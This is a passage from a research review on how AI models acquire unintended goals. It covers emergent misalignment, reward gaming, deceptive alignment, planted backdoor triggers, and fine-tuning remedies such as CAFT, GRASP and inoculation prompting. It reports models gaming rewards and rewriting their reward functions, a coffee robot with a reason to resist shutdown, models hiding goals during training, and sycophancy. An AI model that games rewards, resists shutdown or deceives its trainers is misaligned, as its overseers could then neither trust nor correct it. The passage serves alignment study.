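It is also doubtful whether the result is a goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. A model that praises dictators in one answer and gives bad medical advice in the next isn't obviously working towards anything. Even if the persona account is right, emergent misalignment comes from the data, as a shortcut does, but lacks the single wrong goal that the CoinRun agent had.

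### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to excessive training. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and counted a model as consistently affected only if the version trained on insecure code was significantly more misaligned both times. Two models met this criterion, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions got any worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill.

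Here the model learned the narrow task first, and the broad change followed. That order is odd for a shortcut, because networks usually learn a shortcut early when it is simpler than the intended rule. But the timing doesn't show what changed, and a persona could also gain strength late in training. Betley and colleagues, who followed a smaller model through its fine-tuning, also doubted that early stopping would work. When the training data was reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Stopping early never prevented this without losing too much task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest the reason is that bad medical advice is much closer in meaning to their test questions than code is.

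In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) attribute emergent misalignment entirely to closeness to the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far a model's representation of each of 822 prompts lay from the average representation of the harmful training data. The nearer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That average uses the most predictive layer for each combination, but the pattern held in many layers. For three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

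Li, Dai and colleagues also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that gives the same advice. This cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They then compared the fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to act evil. The answers of the models told to act evil were no worse for nearby prompts than for distant ones. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona.

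That conclusion goes a little too far. An instruction to be evil applies to every prompt by design, so its effect should be even across prompts. In the persona formula, a persona's probability depends on the prompt, so a malicious persona that is more likely on prompts similar to the training data would produce the same slope. The results do count against a single malicious persona that takes over everywhere. The internal direction associated with misalignment after training on insecure code was unrelated to the direction after training on medical advice (their cosine similarity averaged −0.04 in one model), and removing the code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

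*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a third account, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's existing safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that initially better-aligned models deteriorated more fits this account, though such models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. However, Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to lose, so erosion may contribute to the problem but can't be the only cause.

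Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that each explanation rests on different models, data and training settings, so the explanations have not been compared fairly. Their benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, and models with nearly the same overall rate often differ greatly in which kinds they show. Several mechanisms may therefore share one name. The persona account describes the mechanism most like a spurious correlation. As of November 2026, that account is plausible and supported by good evidence, but not established.

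### When training rewards the wrong thing

An agent can also learn the wrong goal because pursuing it earns the reward. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that researchers trained to grab a ball, with people judging its success through a camera. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball, and the judges gave it high marks.

This is reward gaming, which Langosco and colleagues distinguish from goal misgeneralization by whether the agent earns a high training reward. A claw that fools the camera does, while an agent that runs past the coin does not. The two problems need different remedies. In CoinRun, the right-hand end was linked to reward because of where the coins happened to be, and placing a few coins elsewhere weakened that link. With the claw, the judges reward looking successful in every example, so more examples, even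 with new balls and rooms, would strengthen the link as long as the same people watched through the same camera. Someone has to change the judging, perhaps by adding a second camera.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a structural conflict of the same form, in which a classifier could not ignore the ink around skin lesions without losing accuracy. The hate-speech models that learned their annotators' bias are another example. In each case, the pattern is unintended but not spurious relative to the labels or rewards used in training.

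The two causes can produce the same symptom. A chatbot may become long-winded because graders mistake length for quality, or because better answers happen to be longer in the training data. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues trace reliance on a spurious feature such as length in DPO to how much more of it the preferred answers have on average and how closely it is correlated with the core features. A developer could tell the causes apart by asking the graders to compare answers that are equally good but differ in length. If they still choose the longer one, the grading is at fault.

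A model can learn a misaligned goal even if its grading is perfect. Ngo and colleagues list three reasons why such a goal might be consistently correlated with reward: mistaken rewards, spurious correlations, and fixation on the feedback mechanism itself. An example of the third is the goal of making the recorded number as large as possible, which would earn a high reward whatever the number was meant to measure. In simulated tests, language models that had been rewarded for milder forms of gaming occasionally went on to rewrite their own reward function.

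Reward gaming can also lead to emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite work in which models that learned to game their rewards became misaligned more broadly. A link that training rewarded may then spread to situations where it was never rewarded, so the two sources are not always separate in practice.

### Goals that follow from accurate knowledge

Some unwanted goals can arise without a spurious correlation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example, which Ngo and colleagues repeat, of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so if it reasons well, it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Its designers intended the goal, and its belief about the switch is true and often useful, so removing every spurious correlation would leave this reasoning intact.

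Secrecy could arise in the same way. Ngo and colleagues argue that a model with a misaligned long-term goal and enough knowledge of how developers train models could infer that behaving well during training would keep its goal from being changed. They call this deceptive alignment. The goal may have come from an unintended pattern, but the model's reason to hide it would come from accurate knowledge. The model that Marks and colleagues built is a poor guide to this possibility because they trained the secrecy in directly. Ngo and colleagues' argument is mainly about future systems, although their 2025 revision cites an experiment in which Claude models made plans to avoid having their goals changed.

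It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether a model learned a subgoal by habit or worked it out. Many tasks require resources, so training might reinforce acquiring them as a goal in itself, but a capable planner might also infer that resources are useful. Another of Langosco and colleagues' games suggests a way to check. Their agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. An agent that collected keys only because it had worked out that they open chests would have stopped once it had enough. This test can detect a habit only when the subgoal stops being useful, so it would not work on the coffee robot, which has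 a reason to avoid the switch for as long as someone wants coffee.

### How far the claim holds

The claim is right about one mechanism. A wrong goal can survive training, just as a watermark rule does, if it earns the same reward as the intended goal. This almost completely explains the wrong goal in CoinRun, since changing the correlation changed the goal. It is also a good hypothesis for the source of emergent misalignment, though that behaviour may not amount to a goal.

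Spurious correlations do not explain all misdirected goals. A developer who somehow removed every one could still end up with a model that deceives its graders because deception earns higher scores, or one that resists being switched off because it understands what a switch does. Better grading is needed to prevent the deception. Using removal to prevent the resistance would mean deleting true and useful knowledge about the world, which few developers would accept.

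The claim also fails in reverse, because most unintended patterns don't give a model a goal. Learning the capital of Brazil, the usual surroundings of a cow or the look of a carton factory's watermark doesn't make a model pursue anything. Fear of misdirected goals is therefore a reason to closely examine the patterns that determine what an agent seeks or which character a language model adopts, but not a reason to remove the others.

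## Blocking unintended traits during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning examples can teach a model something its developer wants along with an unwanted trait. Deleting the examples would remove both, so some researchers have looked for ways to keep the examples and block the trait. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) and GRASP limit what training can change inside the model, while inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples. All three greatly reduce emergent misalignment on standard test questions. But after inoculation prompting, the misalignment often returns when a prompt resembles the training data, and there is little evidence on whether CAFT and GRASP have the same weakness.

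### Deleting a concept while the model trains

CAFT deletes a concept from a model's representations, as LEACE does, but only during fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual, and record how its representations of some text differ from the original model's.
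2. Find the main directions of that difference. These can be principal components, the directions in which the differences vary most, or features from a sparse autoencoder.
3. Have a person or another language model read the passages that activate each direction most strongly, and pick out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, deleting those directions from its representations throughout.
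5. Stop deleting them once training is over.

If the columns of *Q* are the chosen directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, then step 4 replaces every representation *h* with

$$h - QQ^{\top}h$$

For example, deleting the single direction [1, 0] changes the representation [4, 5] to [0, 5]. Training then has to lower the error without using the first number. When the deletion stops, the model can use the concept again, but fine-tuning should not have taught it to rely on the concept in new ways.

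Casademunt and colleagues cut misaligned responses tenfold in tests of emergent misalignment without making the model worse at its training task. They didn't change the training data or use any examples of the broader misbehaviour. Someone still has to recognise the unwanted concept in step 3, and Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the method had results for only two models and might not scale to others. Riché and colleagues compared methods across nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits and found that CAFT struck a worse balance on average than the best alternatives, but they used their own variant of CAFT and their margins of error were wide.

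### Blocking new reliance with GRASP

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that deleting a concept removes more than necessary. A model may need the concept for the task, and only the link that fine-tuning adds is harmful. Their method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), finds that link without anyone labelling it and blocks it, while leaving the concept in place.

GRASP works on the gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to lower the error. It assumes that the developer fine-tunes with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction Δ*W* to each weight matrix.

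1. Fine-tune the model as usual, which gives a correction Δ*W* for each matrix.
2. For each matrix, find the unit vectors *u* and *v* that make *u*<sup>⊤</sup>Δ*W* *v* as large as possible. Here *v* is the input direction to which the fine-tune made the matrix most sensitive, and *u* is the output direction it affects.
3. Throw the corrections away and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, replace the gradient *G* of each matrix with

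$$G' = G - (u^{\top} G\, v)\, u v^{\top}$$

Suppose that *u* and *v* are both [1, 0] and the gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*Gv* picks out the top-left entry, 3, and *uv*<sup>⊤</sup> is a matrix with 1 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. The subtraction gives

$$G' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

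The 3 would have strengthened the link from the first input direction to the first output direction. Without it, the link keeps the strength it had before fine-tuning, so the model can still use it as before. But the 1 in the top right remains, so training can still strengthen a link from the second input direction to the first output direction. GRASP blocks one route to the trait in each matrix, and the model could in principle learn another.

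The blocking is approximate in practice because the usual training algorithm rescales gradients before applying them. In one model, the share of the correction along the blocked link averaged 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after fine-tuning with GRASP.

### When the strongest direction is the unwanted trait

GRASP can remove the right thing only if the strongest direction of the first fine-tune is the unwanted trait and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that it is, under three assumptions. They write the gradient for training example *i* as

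$$G_i = \alpha_i\, u_S v_S^{\top} + \mu_T + \xi_i$$

where the first term is the trait's contribution, with strength α<sub>i</sub>, μ<sub>T</sub> is the average contribution of the task, and ξ<sub>i</sub> is random variation between examples.

The first assumption is that the trait is coherent: it pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength of the push varies. This fails if the data mixes several personas, or if one persona needs several directions. An extended version of GRASP removes several directions, and a developer can decide how many to remove by looking for a sharp drop in strength after the first few. In the two experiments with published figures, the strongest direction was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as strong as the next.

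Second, the task has to be complex, and its contribution must be spread about equally over some number of directions, *r*. Writing insecure code qualifies because there are many kinds of vulnerability. A task like "answer in capital letters" probably would not qualify, so GRASP might delete the task itself.

The last assumption is that the trait is surprising, meaning that its average strength ᾱ is much larger than the whole task contribution ‖μ<sub>T</sub>‖ and larger than the random variation that remains after averaging over the examples. A model with safety training assigns low probability to malicious answers to coding requests, so learning to give them takes a large change. The assumption fails when the model already assigns high probability to the trait. For example, a model that already links nurses with women would need little change to fit text with the same stereotype, so GRASP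 would probably miss it.

The proof treats the first fine-tune as the average of these gradients, up to scale. Trying the trait's own directions shows that the largest possible value of *u*<sup>⊤</sup>Δ*W* *v* is at least ᾱ − ‖μ<sub>T</sub>‖/√*r*, apart from noise that shrinks with more data. For the directions *u* and *v* that GRASP finds, the same value is at most ᾱ(*u*·*u<sub>S</sub>*)(*v*·*v<sub>S</sub>*) + ‖μ<sub>T</sub>‖/√*r*, again apart from noise. Putting these together gives

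$$(u \cdot u_S)(v \cdot v_S) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2\,\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar{\alpha}\sqrt{r}} - \text{noise}$$

where 1 on the left-hand side would be a perfect match. If the trait is five times as strong as the task and the task has 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9 with plenty of data. If the task has only one direction, the guarantee falls to 0.6. If the trait is no stronger than a task with four directions, the guarantee is zero, which says nothing.

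Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this last case as a strength, because the theorem guarantees nothing when there is no dominant spurious trait. But the procedure still produces a strongest direction for every matrix, and a developer who runs it automatically will block that direction whatever it represents. The researchers suggest inspecting the direction first, which requires some of the human judgment that GRASP was meant to avoid.

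### How well GRASP worked

The main test repeated the insecure-code experiment on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The task score is the share of answers to new coding requests that contained a vulnerability. It was 39.9% before fine-tuning. A higher score is better because the aim was for the model to learn the narrow task without the broad misalignment. The "labelled direction" method blocks gradients as GRASP does, but finds the direction by comparing answers that a judge marked as aligned with answers it marked as misaligned.

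| Method | Misaligned answers | Misaligned, excluding incoherent answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | Not given | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | Not given | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, one pass through the data | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, two passes | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
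| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The fall from 4.0% to zero is a fairer measure than the fall from 59.1% to zero, because most of the 59.1% seems to have been incoherent text. GRASP also took three passes to come close to the task score that ordinary fine-tuning reached in about two, not counting the first fine-tune, which GRASP discards.

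When gradients were blocked along the labelled direction, misalignment came back during the second training pass, apparently because training encoded the persona in other directions. GRASP held up better, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained for only three passes.

They also fine-tuned a much smaller model on bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%, excluding incoherent answers, and the model followed the style of the training data on medical questions as closely as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting the same kind of direction while the finished model was in use reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but it nearly halved the score for following the training data, and the model refused to answer 65 of 800 questions.

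A political test used 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of a right-leaning answer on topics such as immigration and gun control by 0.137, from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, the rise was 0.061. The quality of the financial advice, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 1.69 before any fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. On this measure, the best way to avoid the political drift was not to train on the documents at all.

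### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting needs no access to the model's internals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) begin every training example with a short instruction to show the unwanted trait. They fine-tune on these examples as usual, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

Their simplest example used maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did both in its answers to unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The separation wasn't perfect, because the Spanish instruction also reduced the use of capitals.

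Fine-tuning with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, which covered insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. Under log loss, training pushes on a word's score with strength 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that word. For example, if an instruction to speak Spanish raised the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 90%, the push would shrink from 0.99 to 0.10. GRASP relies on the trait being surprising enough to stand out, whereas inoculation is meant to remove that surprise.

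A two-stage experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first trained a model to speak Spanish when told that it was Bob, and to use capitals when told that it was Alice. They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. In this second stage, the instruction "You are Bob" blocked Spanish about as well as an instruction that mentioned the language, although "You are Alice" blocked capitals less well. In the insecure-code setting, an instruction that was worded much like an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code had no effect.

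The method depends on a prompt that can bring out the trait before training. Riché and colleagues found it unreliable for hate speech that a model refuses to write and for a cipher that a model has not yet learned. They replaced the prompt with an inoculation adapter, a LoRA adapter trained only on the unwanted trait. A developer attaches it while training a second adapter on the real data, then keeps only the second.

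### Whether the trait is gone

The test questions in all of these results looked nothing like the training data. Dubiński and colleagues gave fine-tuned models prompts that resembled it and found what they call conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt contains cues similar to the training data. They examined three common remedies: diluting harmful data with ordinary data, training on ordinary data afterwards, and presenting the harmful behaviour as acceptable.

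| Training | Model | Misaligned on standard questions | Misaligned with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Format the answer as a Python string |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% | Format the answer as a Python string |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions | Fishing, seafood or the sea |
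| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Almost none | 0.41% | Format the answer as a Python string |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Almost none | 7.1% | Says that the answer is for a class |

Dilution was the most misleading of these. GPT-4o's misalignment rate on standard questions stayed under 0.4% even when 90% of its training data was insecure code, so a developer using only those questions would have concluded that mixing in 10% ordinary chat had solved the problem. With the coding cue, the rate at that mixture was 25.0%, hardly higher than with 20% insecure code. Conditional misalignment appeared even when insecure code made up 5% of the data. On some questions, the rate was highest at intermediate mixtures.

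The fish recipes show that the cue can be a subject as well as a format. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and some were harmful in ways unrelated to poisoning food. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a general test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

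The 7.1% somewhat weakens the main evidence for the persona account of emergent misalignment, which came from this teaching version. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same prompt, so the prompt alone did not cause the 7.1%. But GPT-4o reached only 0.3% after training on the teaching version.

Inoculation left the least predictable cues for misalignment. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against malice became misaligned under instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", at rates of up to 31% depending on the instruction. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did. Tan and colleagues had already found that the instruction "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

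Dubiński and colleagues also inoculated models against a persona. Their data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in one distinctive format, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said they were Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculated models almost never did so without the inoculation prompt, but nearly always did with it. In some of the models, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also revived the persona. The outcome varies a great deal. One of the ten training runs failed to suppress the persona at all, and when the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only cues very close to it still revived the persona.

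### What the remedies still achieve

A model that misbehaves only in unusual conditions is better than one that misbehaves everywhere. In the original experiments with undiluted insecure code, coding cues raised GPT-4o's misalignment from 20% to 65%. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the remedies often eliminate misalignment on standard questions and also make it less frequent when the cue is present. Training on 10,000 ordinary chats left very little misalignment, most of it on two of the eight questions.

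Inoculation also worked better when training was closer to how large developers use it. In another experiment, models learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, the inoculation prompt brought out misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer brought out any misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved, but Qwen3-32B did not.

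Adding written reasoning to the training answers also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% with ordinary training answers. It fell to 3.1% when the answers included another model's reasoning about why it was giving a wrong answer, and to 6.3% when that model's answers were used with the reasoning removed.

This may explain why Anthropic, whose models learned from their own answers and reasoned in writing, reported better results. Its researchers found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%, and the company has begun using the technique to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues studied only small-scale fine-tuning on fixed examples, so they can't say how much conditional misalignment remains after full reinforcement learning.

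Early stopping also has mixed results here. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, an early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the same model trained on secure code, but an early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as a fully trained one.

### CAFT and GRASP under the same test

Researchers have tested CAFT with prompts that imitate the training data, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report no such test of GRASP. They used standard questions to measure misalignment and unrelated political topics to measure drift. A score of 0.0% on standard questions does not show that the trait is gone, because diluted models scored close to that but still showed the trait more than 20% of the time when prompts imitated the training data.

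Riché and colleagues tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. After inoculation prompting, all four kinds could bring the unwanted trait back. After training with their basic inoculation adapter, none did, although the model also kept less of the wanted trait. They ran an extended set of these tests on their version of CAFT and describe the conclusions as similar. But those conclusions are mainly about how adapters compare with inoculation prompting, so they don't show how well CAFT resists cues.

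The evidence is more direct for triggers that an attacker plants on purpose. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) used CAFT to suppress features common to many such attacks. On Qwen3-8B, a trigger meant to defeat the model's safety training worked 95% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 3% of the time with CAFT. The weakest result was on Gemma-3-4B, where the success rate of one attack fell only from 32.3% to 29.2%. CAFT can therefore prevent a conditional behaviour that depends on the deleted directions. These results don't show whether accidental cues like fishing trips depend on directions that anyone would think to delete.

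### What makes a cue work

Developers could test for conditional misalignment more thoroughly if they could predict the cues. Similar wording is an unreliable guide, as the truth-seeking prompt showed. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked at the model's representations instead. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against malice and fine-tuned them on five kinds of bad advice. They tried a range of prompts and compared the representation just before each answer with the average representation of the inoculated training examples.

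The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no added prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. The closer a prompt's representation was to the training average, the more misalignment it tended to bring back. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean the measure put the prompts in exactly the right order.

| Suppressed behaviour | Model size | Similarity of representations | Similarity of wording and meaning |
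|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations for capital letters are probably due in part to prompts that forbade capitals. Those prompts look much like the inoculation prompt but contain the opposite instruction.

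Kwon and colleagues measured only correlations, in one family of models. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports an experiment that reduced the similarity directly. During fine-tuning, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the test questions' average representation from the representations of the training prompts. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings. The models still learned from the training data, though not quite as well as usual. Their average error fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 for ordinary fine-tuning. This makes it more likely that similarity inside the model is a cause of misalignment, rather than only correlated with it.

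A developer could use the measure to choose which prompts to test, but only with access to the model's representations and some idea of which training examples are harmful. Neither helps much with a cue nobody has thought to try.

### When clean data weakens a cue and when it strengthens one

Adding clean examples to block an unintended trait can make its hidden trigger more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned lists of numbers carried a hidden tendency to answer in German, along with a trigger. A model fine-tuned on the poisoned lists alone never answered in German. Adding clean lists without the trigger made the trigger more effective. The effect peaked at intermediate mixtures and was strongest when the clean lists closely matched the poisoned ones.

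A small calculation similar to the paper's regression model shows how this can happen. Let *c* = 1 mean that the prompt asks for a list, *t* = 1 that it contains the trigger, and *y* = 1 that the answer has the trait. A model predicts *y* as *w<sub>c</sub>c* + *w<sub>t</sub>t*. In poisoned data all three are always 1, so any weights that add up to 1 fit, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.5 and 0.5. Adding a clean example with *c* = 1, *t* = 0 and *y* = 0 forces *w<sub>c</sub>* to 0 and therefore *w<sub>t</sub>* to 1, so the prediction now depends only on the trigger.

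Including the cue in clean examples weakens its effect without removing it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) replaced up to half of the unwanted answers under an inoculation prompt with clean ones. The prompt then brought out the trait less often, roughly in proportion to the share replaced, but it still worked to a considerable extent. This method also requires a developer to know the cue, which is easy when it is an inoculation prompt but hard when it is something like a mention of a fishing trip.

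Their main method, stratified inoculation prompting, uses a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. They paired the clean examples with many different prompts, including some telling the model not to show the unwanted trait, and added the inoculation prompt to all the other examples. In all six experiments, the unwanted trait leaked into unrelated prompts less than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the model kept more of the wanted trait. Misclassifying a clean example did little harm, but treating an example with the unwanted trait as clean increased the leakage substantially. The model still showed the unwanted trait when explicitly prompted to.

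### When consistency training entrenches a flaw

Since a hidden trait depends on incidental features of the prompt, a developer might try training the model to behave the same way whether or not those features are present. This is called consistency training. Its general objective is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(x, \tau_1),\, f(x, \tau_2)\big)\big]$$

where τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub> are two versions of the same prompt *x*, or two ways of sampling an answer to it, *f* is the model's output or representation, and *d* measures the difference. The right answer appears nowhere in the formula, so a model that is wrong in the same way every time satisfies it perfectly.

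Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on 108 models, each deliberately given one of four flaws. One flaw was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Five of the methods generate answers, then choose, filter or revise them and train the model on the result. The table shows how often consistency training reduced each flaw. A rate of 50% would mean no tendency to reduce or increase it.

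| Flaw | Runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 |
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 |
| Reliance on a spurious correlation | 50% of 173 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 |

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with a cue that tends to bring out the flaw. They train the model to respond to the cued prompt as it does to the neutral one, by matching either its answers or its representations. Both cut reward hacking by about 50 points and emergent misalignment by about 17, but they increased sycophancy by 10 and 19 points.

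Earlier research had found that these paired methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models' behavior before training. An ordinary model is usually honest when the prompt is neutral, so training it to copy its neutral answers extends that honesty to other prompts. Their models were already sycophantic, often even on neutral prompts. For the same reason, this training might stop a cue from affecting a model that is safe without it, but it would be a poor choice for a model whose ordinary answers are the problem.

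Picking the highest-scoring of several answers can also make a flaw more common. Africa and Mani prove that this happens when higher scores are correlated with the flaw, and that the flaw becomes less common when they are correlated with its absence. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the honest ones. The best of three answers is then sycophantic unless all three are honest, so the rate of sycophancy rises from 50% to 87.5%.

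But in their experiments, scores had little connection with the flaws, and training on a single unselected answer often changed reward hacking just as much. They conclude that most of the effect comes from training on the model's own answers, whose overall distribution differs from its usual behaviour. Sycophancy was an exception. Training on single answers left it about the same, while some methods that choose or revise answers increased it by 4 to 8 points. This is probably because sycophantic answers nearly all follow one pattern of agreement and praise, whereas attempts at reward hacking vary widely and so don't reinforce one another.

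Sycophancy increased mainly in base models, which have had no training as assistants. In Llama 3.1, it rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed in the versions trained to follow instructions. The five answer-generating methods were no more likely to weaken the spurious correlation between mentions of ambiance in restaurant reviews and the ratings than to strengthen it. A stable shortcut produces consistent answers, so requiring consistency doesn't discourage the model from using it.

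## Finding unintended patterns and deciding which to remove

Most removal methods, including Group DRO and inoculation prompting, require a developer to know the pattern in advance. Automated searches now find many patterns that people had missed, but no search can show that it has found them all. Some of the patterns found may also be worth keeping.

### Why no search can prove its list complete

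People searching for unintended patterns can test only the patterns they can describe, on the inputs they try. Forty yes-or-no properties of an input, such as whether it asks for code or mentions fish, can combine in about a trillion ways, and a model could behave differently for any one combination. The fine-tuned models that misbehaved when a user mentioned fishing did well on standard tests because those tests didn't mention fishing.

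Random testing can show that a failure is probably rare, but it can't rule the failure out. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, a failure rate of one in a thousand is still plausible, which would mean about a thousand failures a day for a chatbot with a million daily conversations. This calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the model receives in use.

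### Letting a language model propose the patterns

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases in a reward model without a list of suspects. Their method has five steps:

1. Several language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers and scores, and suggests attributes that the high-scoring answers tend to share.
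3. For each attribute, a language model rewrites answers to add or remove it, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as a judge and picks the better one.
5. The most promising attributes go forward, a language model suggests variations on them, and the process repeats from step 3.

The strength of the reward model's preference for an attribute *A* is the average difference in reward between the two versions:

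$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the reward, and the two *y*s are the answers with and without the attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if *R*(*A*) is positive but the judge prefers the answer with the attribute less than half the time.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a standard ranking of reward models. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidate patterns, all from seven of the topics. Ten held up on new prompts. For instance, when a question was about a made-up event, the reward model tended to give higher scores to answers with invented details. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the altered answers only 15.6% of the time.

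The search found by luck that the reward model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model suggested spelling errors as an attribute. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with spelling errors, but later variations on that attribute led to doubled words and then to extra spaces.

To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a reward model, such as a preference for answers that open with "Sure". The language model was most likely to suggest the right attribute when some of the sampled answers had it and others didn't. It can't start from an attribute that appears in none of them. Wang and colleagues think they probably missed some biases, but no obvious and pervasive ones. The search also misses any bad habit that both the reward model and the judge, Claude Sonnet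 4.5, favor.

### Checking whether the model uses the pattern

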